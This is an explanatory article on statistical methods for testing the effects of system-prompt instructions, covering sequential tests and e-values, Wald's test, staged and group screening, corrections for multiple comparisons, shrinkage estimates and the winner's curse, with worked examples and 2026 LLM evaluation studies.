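Suppose that an operator plans to run 1,000 tasks with and without an instruction, computes a p-value after every 200 tasks, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. If the instruction has no effect, the operator will still declare one about 14% of the time. The estimated effect drifts up and down by chance as outputs accumulate, and each look is another opportunity to catch it at an extreme. (Five separate experiments would give at least one false positive 23% of the time. The rate is lower here because later looks reuse the earlier data.)

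| Equally spaced looks | False positive rate with a threshold of 0.05 at each look | Threshold per look that restores 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.029 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.011 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

The statistician Klim McPherson published the figures for ten looks in 1974, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks the p-value continuously, with no limit on the number of looks, is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

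Few operators would do this deliberately, but a team does it on a small scale when it sees p = 0.08, runs another 200 tasks to be sure and then reports p = 0.04.

### A bet on an instruction

The following test allows the operator to look after every task and stop at any time:

1. Start with evidence of 1.
2. Draw a task at random and run it once with the instruction and once without.
3. If both runs pass or both fail, ignore the pair.
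4. If only the run with the instruction passes, multiply the evidence by 1.4. If only the run without it passes, multiply by 0.6.
5. Declare that the instruction helps if the evidence reaches 20. Otherwise go back to step 2.

This works like a bet. A player starts with $1 and, before each differing pair, stakes 40% of their money at even odds on the instruction winning. If the instruction makes no difference, the money is equally likely to be multiplied by 1.4 or 0.6. The average multiplier is (1.4 + 0.6)/2 = 1, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, a player who always quit at $20 would leave with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The false positive rate is therefore at most 5%, however often the operator checks the results.

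The evidence is also a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the results are under two hypotheses. If an instruction that works would win 70% of the differing pairs, a win is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as probable as with no effect, and a loss is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times as probable. Evidence of 20 means the whole series of results is 20 times as probable with a 70% preference as with none.

The product is an e-value, which measures evidence against a hypothesis and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of bet to find which of two models people prefer.

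How many pairs the test needs depends on how fast the evidence grows. With a true preference of 70%, the logarithm of the evidence rises by an average of 0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 = 0.082 per differing pair. Reaching 20 takes ln 20 / 0.082, or about 36 differing pairs. If a fifth of the tasks give different results with and without the instruction, this means about 180 tasks and 360 outputs. Individual tests vary a lot around this average:

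| Losses so far | Wins needed to reach 20 | Instruction's share of differing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 100% |
| 2 | 12 | 86% |
| 5 | 17 | 77% |
| 11 | 26 | 70% |
| 20 | 40 | 67% |

In an earlier example, 12 tasks passed only with the instruction and 6 passed only without it. The evidence from those 18 pairs is 1.4¹² × 0.6⁶, or about 2.6. This is weak evidence, but the operator can keep running more tasks, which an ordinary test would not allow.

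The bet has to suit the size of the effect. If the true preference is 60%, staking 40% each time is too much, and the evidence drifts very slightly downward. Multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8 suit a 60% preference, but the evidence then takes about 149 differing pairs to reach 20. Preferences this small matter because a 4-point gain in pass rate, with a fifth of the tasks differing, is a preference of only about 60%. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues avoid guessing the preference by setting each bet from the win rate so far. The test remains valid because every bet depends only on earlier results.

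An operator who also wants to detect harm can run a second bet in the opposite direction on the same pairs and stop when either bet reaches 40. The higher limit keeps the total false positive rate at 5%.

This test is no shorter on average than an ordinary one. A fixed-size test with a one-sided 5% threshold and 80% power would need about 37 differing pairs to detect the 70% preference. The advantage of the bet is that the operator doesn't have to choose the number of pairs in advance and can continue when the result is unclear.

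### Wald's two limits

The bet above has no rule for giving up, so a test of a useless instruction would usually go on until the money ran out. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, adds a lower limit. It uses the same multipliers, and both limits come from the error rates. For a 5% false positive rate and a 20% chance of missing a real 70% preference, they are:

- Upper limit: 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. The operator declares that the instruction helps.
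- Lower limit: 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21. The operator stops and treats the instruction as having no effect.

The upper limit is 16 rather than 20 because some tests of useful instructions now end at the lower limit. Results that end a test at 16 are at least 16 times as probable with a 70% preference as with none. If 80% of tests with a 70% preference end there, then at most 80%/16 = 5% of tests with no preference can. Without a lower limit, every test of an instruction with a 70% preference eventually reaches the upper limit, so that limit has to be 100%/5% = 20. Brannath and Fischer (2026) make the same connection in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, noting that the product of likelihood ratios is Wald's test with the lower limit removed.

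By Wald's approximations, the sequential test needs an average of about 23 differing pairs if the preference is real and 15 if there is none, compared with 37 for the fixed test. The true averages are slightly higher because the evidence usually overshoots the limit. Many lines in a long prompt probably have no effect on the pass rate, so stopping their tests early may save more than confirming the useful lines quickly.

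A test can end at the lower limit even when the instruction has an effect. With a true preference of 60%, this happens about two times in three. An operator who cares about effects that small has to design the test to detect them, and it will then take much longer.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies Wald's test to agents after a change to their prompts, tools or models. In one example, the agent should pass 90% of its tasks and the test has to detect a fall to 80%. The paper says a fixed test needs 109 trials, while Wald's test needs an average of 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. The figure of 34 appears to be a mistake, since Wald's formula gives about 54 in both cases, but 54 is still about half the number for a fixed test. In Bhardwaj's experiments, the reduction was 78%.

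### Confidence sequences and group-sequential plans

An operator often wants to know how large an effect is, not just whether it exists. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each output, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) describe how to construct one in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The analyst runs a separate bet against every possible value, and the interval consists of the values against which the evidence is still below 20.

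The tradeoff is a wider interval. Suppose the instruction has won 26 differing pairs and lost 11. A standard interval for its preference runs from 54% to 83%. A simple confidence sequence, which spreads its bets evenly over all possible preferences, gives 45% to 89%. This range includes 50%, even though the bet on a 70% preference has just passed 20 on the same data. That bet grew faster because it staked everything on one guess, which happened to be right.

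Clinical trials more often use group-sequential plans. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* explains that researchers set a maximum number of patient groups and test after each one, using a stricter significance threshold that depends on the planned number of tests. With five tests, the threshold is 0.016 for each. These plans suit prompt experiments that run in batches overnight. The maximum length has to be about 23% longer than a fixed test to keep the same 80% power, and the experiment may run that long if the effect is smaller than hoped. Other plans use very strict thresholds early and a final one close to 0.05, so they rarely stop early but need hardly any extra length.

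A group-sequential plan must fix in advance when the data will be analyzed. E-values are more flexible because they can be multiplied across batches. If a test ends on Monday with an e-value of 8 and a new batch on Thursday gives 3, the combined e-value is 24, which is valid even if Monday's result was the reason for running Thursday's batch. P-values from separate batches need a special rule. One rule multiplies the two p-values and rejects the null hypothesis if the product is below about 0.0087. If the first batch gives p = 0.05, the second needs p below about 0.17, and the operator can choose the second batch's size after seeing the first result.

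Brannath and Fischer show that rules of this kind are formally equivalent to tests with e-values. The two approaches differ mainly in emphasis. The clinical designs use the whole 5% false positive rate to gain power, while e-value tests usually leave some of it unused in return for the freedom to continue testing. A group-sequential plan is usually better for an operator who can plan the batches, and e-values are better when nobody knows how long the testing will go on.

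### Savings measured in 2026

Several studies from 2026 measured how much early stopping saves when testing language models. One of them, *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026), applied a group-sequential plan to the records of 206 models that read images. Estimating one model's score to within 2.5 points took a fifth of the test questions. When comparing two models, the plan usually saved at least 60% of the questions if their scores were more than 2 points apart, but it typically needed the whole set if they were less than 1.2 points apart.

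That last result is the most relevant to prompts, because deleting one line will often change the score by less than 1.2 points. The researchers' "equivalence" rule helps here by stopping the comparison once the difference is clearly smaller than a margin set in advance, such as 2 points. The rule greatly reduced the number of questions needed for models that were nearly tied.

Arviv and colleagues also compared their method with a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. The fixed sample separated 55% of 1,000 pairs of models, and the sequential method separated 76%. The sequential method did better because it continued when the result was unclear, and it could use up to 14,400 questions on a difficult pair. The researchers note that the fixed test has more power for the same number of questions.

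In August 2026, Pilditch published results for a Bayesian stopping rule developed at the UK AI Security Institute. After each batch of trials, the software estimates the model's score and a range that contains it with 97% probability, given the data and the starting assumptions. It stops when this range is narrower than 5 points or when more data barely narrows it. To compare early results with full ones, Pilditch ran all 2,000 planned trials (200 questions, ten times each) in each of nine settings and recorded where the software would have stopped. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials, 81% on average, and the score at the stopping point differed from the full score by 0.6 points on average on a 100-point scale.

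Savings were smallest for pass-or-fail scores, at 73% on average, and largest for continuous scores, at 95%. An operator who can grade answers on a fine scale will therefore need fewer outputs. But the savings also depend on the size of the original plan, and Pilditch expects smaller savings when that plan has fewer questions or repeats.

The precision of the pass-or-fail estimates is more doubtful. One setting had a pass rate of about 50% and stopped after at most about 800 trials. At 800 trials, the 97% margin is nearly 4 points either way, well above the target of 2.5, so the run presumably stopped under the second rule. In a separate simulation, ranges meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples, not early stopping. In Bayesian statistics, the reason for stopping does not affect how the data should be interpreted,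 but that doesn't guarantee a 5% false positive rate. An operator who needs that guarantee can get it from one of the tests above.

Some methods also choose which tasks to run. Hsu and Shekhar, in a preliminary paper from July 2026, used the results of earlier models to predict which questions would be most informative about a new one. They tested several ways of choosing questions on simulated models with 500 questions each. No method was best throughout, and with the betting method, picking questions at random was competitive in all five main settings. The paper does not give a single figure for savings. The result is encouraging for operators because random selection is the easiest method and needs no past data.

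Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had more success with a language model that predicted which questions would separate two models. It needed fewer comparisons than random selection in 57% to 59% of cases, a modest advantage. Their full method ranked 17 to 46 models using 7% to 22% of the available human judgments. Much of that saving comes from sorting the models, so that most pairs never need a direct comparison. Sorting doesn't help an operator who has one deployed prompt and wants to know whether to delete a line.

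The choice of tasks matters most for rare failures. Zhou and colleagues used an automated auditor to search for groups of questions that a model answers badly, updating an e-value after each answer. When the weak area was known in advance, 15 to 25 answers were enough to show that the model fell below the required standard. This is another reason to test "Ask before deleting a file" only on tasks that involve deleting files.

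*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for cheaper evaluation, concludes that these savings from early stopping depend on the difficulty of the comparison. A test ends quickly when the effect is large but uses most of its budget when the effect is close to the smallest one of interest.

### Experiments in stages

Early results can also determine what to test next. Take the seven-line prompt in which A (run the tests) adds 8 points on average, B (the word limit) subtracts 6, and the two interact. An experiment in four stages could go like this:

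1. *Screening.* The operator runs the eight-version fraction with about 2,060 outputs in total, which gives each effect a standard error of 2 points. A, B and D appear to have effects of +8, −6 and −4. D's estimate might really be an interaction.
2. *Resolving the ambiguity.* The operator runs the eight reversed versions (a foldover) with another 2,060 outputs. D's own effect turns out to be about zero, and the −4 belongs to an interaction, most likely between A and B.
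3. *Measuring near the deployed prompt.* The operator keeps the other five lines in place and runs the four combinations of A and B, with 400 outputs each. Deleting B raises the pass rate by about 10 points, with a standard error of 3.2.
4. *Confirmation.* The operator compares the deployed prompt with the version without B on new tasks, using 330 outputs for each.

The staged experiment takes about 6,400 outputs in total. Deleting one line at a time, with enough outputs to detect any 4-point removal effect, took almost 16,500. This comparison makes the staged experiment look slightly better than it is, because its estimate of A's removal effect is too imprecise to be very useful. But A clearly helps on average, and the operator has no plan to delete it.

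The confirmation stage needs new tasks because effects that stand out in a screening experiment tend to be exaggerated. It also tests the exact prompt the operator intends to deploy, which the first two stages did not include.

The second stage is needed only because the small fraction mixes effects. With a new random version for every output, the operator could go straight from screening to the third stage. Stages would still be useful, because measuring removal effects directly takes too many outputs to do for more than a few lines. An operator with a 39-line prompt might screen every line with 4,120 outputs, then measure the removal effects of the five most doubtful lines with 2,060 outputs per version. That takes about 16,500 outputs, compared with 82,400 for measuring all 39 removal effects.

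*Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments* (2026) describes an automated method that runs a small batch, scores every factor, drops the lowest-scoring ones and repeats. In a simulated example, it found all five of the factors that mattered out of 80. A single round of lasso regression on a problem of that size typically selects about 19 factors. The method's third round needed only two more runs. With pass-or-fail outputs, two runs would provide almost no information, so each round of a prompt experiment has to be much larger.

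The method sets a dropped factor to its default or cheapest level. For an instruction, the default is to leave it in the prompt, while the cheapest option is to delete it. Leaving it in is safer because the remaining instructions are then tested in nearly the same context as in the deployed prompt, so their estimated effects are closer to the effects of removing them from it.

Dropping factors early is risky if they matter only in combination. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026), another automated method, assumes a strict form of heredity, in which two factors can interact only if each has an effect of its own. Prompts can break this rule, as the experiment by An and colleagues showed. A long list of "inactive" lines therefore needs a joint deletion test before the lines are removed.

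### Deleting instructions in blocks

Group screening tests many instructions at once by deleting them together. If exactly one of 32 lines affects the response, the operator can find it in five rounds. The operator first deletes 16 lines and compares the result with that of the deployed prompt. If the response changes, the active line is among those 16, and otherwise it is among the other 16. The operator then restores the full prompt, deletes half of the remaining candidates, and repeats the process until one line is left. Woods and Lewis describe a more general version, sequential bifurcation, which allows several active factors by splitting every group that affects the response.

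Five rounds require far fewer comparisons than 32 separate deletions, but each round needs enough outputs to detect the effect through the noise. To detect a 4-point change in pass rate with 80% power per round, the deployed prompt and five shortened versions would need about 12,400 outputs in total. All five rounds would then be correct only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Raising this to 80% would take roughly 3,500 outputs per version. Testing randomly drawn versions would detect the same effect with 4,120 outputs in total, because every output helps to test every line.

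Halving works better for large, obvious effects. If a chatbot gives offensive replies to 30% of certain messages with its current prompt and to 1% without the line that causes them, a few dozen outputs per round are enough. xAI could have searched its eleven appended lines this way in four rounds if only one line was responsible.

The method fails when effects in a block cancel. In the invented prompt, deleting A alone lowers the pass rate by 4 points and deleting B alone raises it by 10. Deleting both lowers it from 69% to 67%. An operator who saw this 2-point change would probably leave the block alone and never discover that removing the word limit would help a lot. Sequential bifurcation avoids this problem by assuming that every effect has the same sign, but an operator has no reason to expect that of a prompt.

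Bisection also fails when several lines can each cause the behavior on their own. If any one of three lines is enough to cause the offensive replies, deleting a block that contains only two of them changes nothing, because the third remains. An operator who assumes that one line is responsible will conclude that it is in the other half, and will end up blaming whichever line is left at the end.

It helps if the operator starts from a prompt without any of the suspect lines and adds blocks instead of deleting them. Any block with one of the three lines will then produce the offensive replies. Adding blocks can miss lines that are harmful only together, which deletion would find. Woods and Lewis describe a variant of sequential bifurcation that uses reversed versions in much the same way. If the two analyses identify different factors, the factors probably interact.

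### What early stopping costs

A test that stops when the evidence is strong tends to stop when chance has made the effect look large. If the true preference is 70%, the test with multipliers of 1.4 and 0.6 reaches a decision within 19 differing pairs in about 31% of cases, and in all of those the instruction has won at least 79% of the pairs. Tests that run for a long time end with estimates that are too low, such as 67% (40 wins out of 60). The decision that the instruction helps is still valid in both cases, but the observed share of wins is a poor estimate of how much it helps.

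The simplest remedy is to collect a fixed number of new outputs after the decision and use only those for the estimate. An operator who can't collect more outputs can report the confidence sequence, which remains valid but is wide. Exaggeration matters most when a line both helps and harms, because overestimating the benefit could lead the operator to keep a word limit that does more harm than good.

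Early results can also differ systematically from later ones. If many agent sessions run in parallel, the first to finish tend to come from easy tasks. An operator who updates the evidence whenever a pair finishes may stop before counting any difficult task. Pilditch recommends shuffling the tasks. The operator should also process the results in the shuffled order, even if that means waiting for slow sessions.

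Changes in the model are harder to deal with. Bhardwaj's test compares an agent's pass rate with a fixed standard, so it can't distinguish a harmful edit to the prompt from a provider's update to the model. Running both versions of the prompt side by side mostly solves this problem for a single comparison, but not for an experiment in stages. In the example above, D's estimate changed from −4 in the first batch to +4 in the second, and the operator attributed the change to an interaction. If the provider had updated the model between batches, the same results could mean that D was harmful before the update and helpful after it.

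To check whether the model was updated between stages, the operator can rerun two or three of the first-stage versions alongside the second stage. This would reveal a large update, though a small change in the effect of one line could still go unnoticed. If the operator expects to need the second batch anyway, it is safer to run both batches together in random order. The operator then can't stop after the first batch, but generating the extra outputs is usually less work than figuring out whether an update caused a difference between the batches.

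## Multiple comparisons across instructions, behaviors and models

An experiment on a system prompt usually tests many effects at once, and every test is another chance of a false positive. The invented prompt with 11 instructions has 11 main effects and 55 two-way interactions, so there are 66 possible effects on the pass rate alone. An operator who also measures answer length and the share of code with comments, on two models, has 396 effects to test. If none of these effects were real, about 20 of them would still be statistically significant at a threshold of 0.05.

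Usually some effects are real. Suppose that 10 of 100 tested effects are real and that the experiment has 80% power to detect each one. The operator can expect to find 8 of the 10, along with 4.5 of the 90 that don't exist. More than a third of the findings are then false, even though each test has a false positive rate of only 5%. (Repeated looks at a single test raise the error rate too, but that problem has its own corrections.)

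### Two error rates

A family is the set of tests that the analyst corrects together, and the family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among them. If none of the instructions has any effect and each test uses a threshold of 0.05, this rate is 43% for 11 independent tests and 97% for 66.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among all effects declared real, with the share counted as zero if there are no findings. It equals the family-wise error rate when no effect is real, because any finding is then false. When many effects are real, the false discovery rate is much easier to keep low, since one false finding among 20 is a share of only 5%.

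### Ten p-values and three corrections

Suppose an operator tests ten instructions. The table lists the p-values in order, with the threshold that each has to meet under three corrections:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
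| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without any correction, six instructions pass.

- *Bonferroni* divides 0.05 by the number of tests and compares every p-value with the result, 0.005. Two instructions pass. Ten chances of 0.5% can't add up to more than 5%, so this controls the family-wise error rate.
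- *Holm* works down the list. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the third with 0.05/8, and stops at the first failure. Here 0.012 is above 0.0063, so again two pass.
- *Benjamini–Hochberg* compares the *k*-th smallest p-value with *k* × 0.05/10. It looks for the last one that passes and declares that effect and all those above it. The last is 0.018, so four pass.

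Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and is never stricter. The guarantee holds because, until the first false positive, every declared effect is real, so all the instructions that do nothing are still left to test. The threshold is therefore no looser than a Bonferroni threshold for those instructions alone. A third p-value of 0.006 would have passed Holm's test but failed Bonferroni's.

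The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of declared effects that are false. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, explain the procedure as a way of estimating that share. If the operator declares every effect with a p-value up to 0.018, ten tests should give at most 10 × 0.018 = 0.18 false positives on average. Four effects meet that cutoff, so the estimated share is 0.18/4, or 4.5%. Raising the cutoff to 0.041 would admit six effects and increase the estimate to 0.41/6, or 6.8%. An operator who could tolerate 10% would therefore declare all six.

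### What the corrections cost

In the example with 100 tests, the corrections remove most of the false findings and many of the true ones (the Benjamini–Hochberg figures are approximate):

| Rule | Real effects found, out of 10 | False findings |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8 | 4.5 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 4 | 0.2 |
| Bonferroni | 2.5 | 0.05 |

More outputs can restore the lost power. To detect an effect with 80% power after a Bonferroni correction, an experiment needs about 1.7 times as many outputs for 11 tests, 2.3 times as many for 66 and 2.8 times as many for 396. The factorial that needed about 4,100 outputs for its main effects would need about 7,100 after correcting for 11 tests. The required number of outputs grows much more slowly than the number of tests, so an operator who has already planned a large experiment can measure a few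 more behaviors with a modest increase in outputs.

The choice of correction often matters less than the amount of data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares corrections on simulated pass/fail results with 15 to 1,000 items. The power to identify the best option was 21.0% with Bonferroni, 21.9% with Holm and 26.0% with Benjamini–Hochberg. All three were also too conservative, with family-wise error rates of about 2.5% instead of 5%, and far lower rates with only 15 items.

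### Which error rate to control

For screening, controlling the false discovery rate is usually the better choice. A false finding at that stage leads to one unnecessary follow-up test, while a missed effect may never be tested again. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), an analysis of individual edits to prompts, uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure because it suits exploratory work with many tests.

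The family-wise error rate is more suitable than the false discovery rate when a single mistake would be serious. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, apply both rates to the choice of prompts and other settings. A candidate is approved only if a test rejects the hypothesis that its true failure rate is above an acceptable level. The analyst can limit either the probability of approving any unreliable candidate or the expected share of approved candidates that are unreliable. The second guarantee is weak protection for an operator who will deploy only one of the approved prompts, such as the shortest, because that prompt may well be an unreliable one.

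Controlling the false discovery rate doesn't show which findings are false. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), 77 of 166 tests pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5%, so about four of the 77 could be false.

### Dependent tests

Bonferroni and Holm are valid under any dependence between the tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires independent tests or a particular kind of positive dependence, roughly that a small p-value in one test never makes small p-values in other tests less likely.

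In a balanced factorial, the estimates of the main effects are nearly independent. Deleting one line at a time makes the estimates positively dependent, because every comparison uses the same outputs from the deployed prompt. If those outputs happen to score badly, every line looks harmful. The average share of findings that are false may still be below 5%, but the false findings tend to occur together, so one unlucky experiment could lead an operator to delete half the prompt. Collecting extra outputs from the deployed prompt makes this less likely.

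Other designs create negative dependence. Each of Xie and colleagues' prompts had exactly three instructions, so adding one meant leaving out another. For ten tests, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that allows any dependence divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/10, or about 2.9. Only the first of the ten p-values above would then pass, so this version is stricter than Bonferroni here.

E-values avoid this penalty. *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) describes a counterpart of Benjamini–Hochberg that is valid under any dependence between the tests. With *m* instructions, the procedure counts the *k* largest e-values as findings if the smallest of them is at least *m*/(0.05*k*). For ten instructions, one finding needs an e-value of at least 200, two need at least 100 each, and four need at least 50 each. The bet described earlier stops at 20 when it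 is the only test, so an operator with ten such bets has to let them run longer.

### Which tests belong to a family

Researchers differ widely in which tests they correct together as a family. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) tests 20 features of writing and corrects separately for each model and prompt level. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) groups all the tests of each model into one family. The sycophancy study uses a single family of 166 tests, on the grounds that the false discovery rate applies to everything a paper reports.

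This choice can determine which findings pass. Suppose the ten p-values above are for one of ten responses, and the 90 p-values for the other responses are all above 0.1. In a single family of 100, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for the smallest p-value is 0.0005, and nothing passes. With ten separate families, four findings pass. But if no instruction affected anything, using ten separate families would give a 40% chance of at least one false finding.

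Adding tests can also make a correction too lenient. Suppose the operator tests whether each of 11 lines raises compliance with the request it makes, and all 11 clearly do. The operator then adds 11 tests of the pass rate, which none of the lines affects, and applies Benjamini–Hochberg to all 22. The 11 obvious effects raise the threshold for the next-smallest p-value to 12 × 0.05/22, or 0.027. The chance of declaring at least one false effect on the pass rate is then about 26%, compared with 5% if the pass-rate tests were corrected as their own family.

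Epidemiologists have argued about whether any principle can determine which comparisons belong in the same family, meaning the set that is corrected together. Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing*, argue that Bayesian methods can distinguish relevant adjustments from irrelevant ones, but methods based on error rates cannot. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, reply that the purpose of the analysis determines the family under either approach. For example, a study of workplace chemicals shouldn't include the effects of age and sex in its correction, because nobody expects those effects to resemble the effects of chemicals.

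Greenland and Hofman's answer is more useful for prompts. A reasonable family is the set of tests that an operator will read together to make one kind of decision. Tests of how the 11 lines affect the pass rate would be one family, and tests of how they affect compliance would be another. If one prompt serves two models and a line stays when it helps either, the tests on both models belong in the same family. The operator should write down the families before seeing any results, because it is easy to group the tests afterwards in a way that keeps a favorite finding significant.

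### A study that corrected each metric separately

Gupta and Buryi (2026), in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, tested how two models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, respond to system prompts about neurodivergent users, such as people with autism or ADHD. They compared three conditions: no system prompt, a description of the user's profile, and the same profile with four added instructions. The instructions were to use headings and lists, break tasks into small steps, avoid advising the user to hide their traits, and acknowledge the user's experience before giving advice. Gupta and Buryi collected one output for each combination of two models, three conditions, four profiles and 24 questions, for a total of 576.

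They applied Holm's correction within each metric. These are some of the differences from having no system prompt, with corrected p-values:

| Metric | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | +38.8 tokens (p = 0.005) | +83.8 tokens (p < 10⁻⁸) |
| Headings per answer | +1.57 (p < 10⁻⁸) | +2.24 (p < 10⁻¹⁵) |
| Words per step | +6.0 (p = 0.005) | +12.6 (p < 10⁻⁷) |

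A family with only two comparisons needs very little correction, since Holm's method just doubles the smaller p-value. But the study had about 19 metrics, and an additional Bonferroni correction across them would multiply each p-value by 19. The effects of the full prompt would easily remain significant, and so would the profile's effect on headings. The profile's effects on answer length and words per step would not, since their corrected p-values would be about 0.1.

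A correction for multiple comparisons can't fix p-values that were already wrong. In the group without a system prompt, the four profiles don't change the input, so the 192 outputs came from only 24 distinct prompts, each run four times on each of the two models. The researchers ran them at temperature zero, where repeated outputs are often very similar. The analysis accounted for differences between questions but not for this repetition, so its p-values are probably too small. This hardly matters for the largest effects but could matter for those with p-values near 0.005.

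The researchers handled one aspect of multiplicity well by deciding in advance to treat any measure on which their two model judges disagreed too much as exploratory. The judges scored six kinds of harm, and only two measures met the standard. One was how far an answer encouraged users to hide their traits, on a scale from 0 to 4. The full prompt lowered this score from 0.56 to 0.31 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.78 to 0.50 for the GPT-5 model, while the profile alone changed it by 0.02 at most. Gupta and Buryi attribute the drop mainly to the instruction against such advice and the one about acknowledging the user's experience. That is plausible, but they always used the four instructions together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Testing every combination of the four would take 16 versions of the prompt and give 76 main effects across the 19 metrics, which would make the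 choice of family of tests much more important.

### When deletion is the default

The usual corrections for multiple comparisons reduce the risk of declaring effects that don't exist. Whether this protects the prompt depends on what the experimenter does with instructions that have no declared effect.

If the operator keeps a line unless a test shows that it does harm, a false positive means deleting a harmless line, and correction makes that rarer. But an operator who wants a short prompt may delete every line that has no proven benefit. Correction then makes a line more likely to be deleted. Suppose all the effects in the ten-line example are improvements. The operator keeps six lines without correction, four with Benjamini–Hochberg, and two with Bonferroni or Holm.

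The same happens in the example with 100 tests if each test covers a different line. Of the 10 useful lines, the operator would delete 2 without correction, about 6 with Benjamini–Hochberg and 7.5 with Bonferroni. In return, Bonferroni would remove the 4.5 useless lines kept without correction, which saves a few tokens per request.

Greenland and Hofman write that the Bonferroni correction makes sense only when real effects are very unlikely and false positives do vastly more harm than missed effects. Pruning a prompt is often the opposite case, because most lines were added for some reason and keeping a useless line usually does less harm than deleting a useful one. An operator who still wants deletion as the default can reverse the test and require evidence that a deletion does no serious harm (a non-inferiority test). A false positive is then a harmful deletion, which the correction makes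 less likely.

### Shrinking the estimates instead

Some statisticians would replace all these corrections with a hierarchical model, which treats the effects as draws from a common distribution and uses that distribution to move the estimates closer together. The usual corrections leave the estimates unchanged and widen their intervals. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that effects are rarely exactly zero, so it makes little sense to organize an analysis around that possibility. They worry more about getting an effect's sign or size wrong.

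For a prompt, the natural center is zero. Suppose the true effects follow a normal distribution around zero with variance *τ*², and each estimate has a standard error *e*. The best estimate of each effect is then

Adjusted effect = estimate × *τ*² / (*τ*² + *e*²)

Take 11 instructions with standard errors of 1.4 points. The estimate for A is +8.5, for B −5.6 and for J +2.9, and the other eight are between −2.3 and +1.9. The calculation has three steps:

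1. The average squared estimate is 11.4.
2. Sampling error accounts for 1.4², or about 2.0, of this, which leaves 9.4 for *τ*².
3. Each estimate shrinks by a factor of 9.4/11.4, or 0.82.

The adjusted effects are +7.0 for A, −4.6 for B and +2.4 for J. The interval for J excluded zero before the adjustment but now runs from −0.1 to +4.9. If the 11 estimates had varied no more than expected by chance, *τ*² would be zero and every estimate would shrink to zero. The adjustment therefore shrinks the estimates less when there is more evidence of effects overall.

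In this example, the true effects are +8 for A, −6 for B and zero for the other nine lines. Shrinking reduces the total squared error by about 20%, but it makes the estimates for A and B worse. A normal distribution poorly describes the effects when two lines matter and nine do nothing. A distribution with most effects near zero and a few large ones would shrink the estimates for those nine lines more and the estimates for A and B less, but its shape is hard to estimate from 11 effects.

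Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach "puts more of a burden on the model." Their main example has one childhood program at eight sites, where similar effects are likely. Eleven instructions each ask for something different, so the results for a line about tests may be little help in estimating the effect of a line about deleting files. Pooling is easier to justify for one instruction across several language models, or for groups of similar instructions. A hierarchical model doesn't guarantee a particular false positive rate, and as Greenland and Hofman point out, it doesn't determine how serious each kind of mistake is. For an operator who has to rank many lines by their likely effect, shrinkage still seems better than a list of passes and failures.

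### The winner's curse

The largest estimate in an experiment is probably too large, because a line is more likely to rank first if random error has raised its estimate. This bias is called the winner's curse. If none of the 11 lines has an effect and the standard error is 1.4 points, the largest estimate will average 2.2 points. If the true effects vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the largest estimate will average about 3.9 points, but that line's true effect will average only 2.6.

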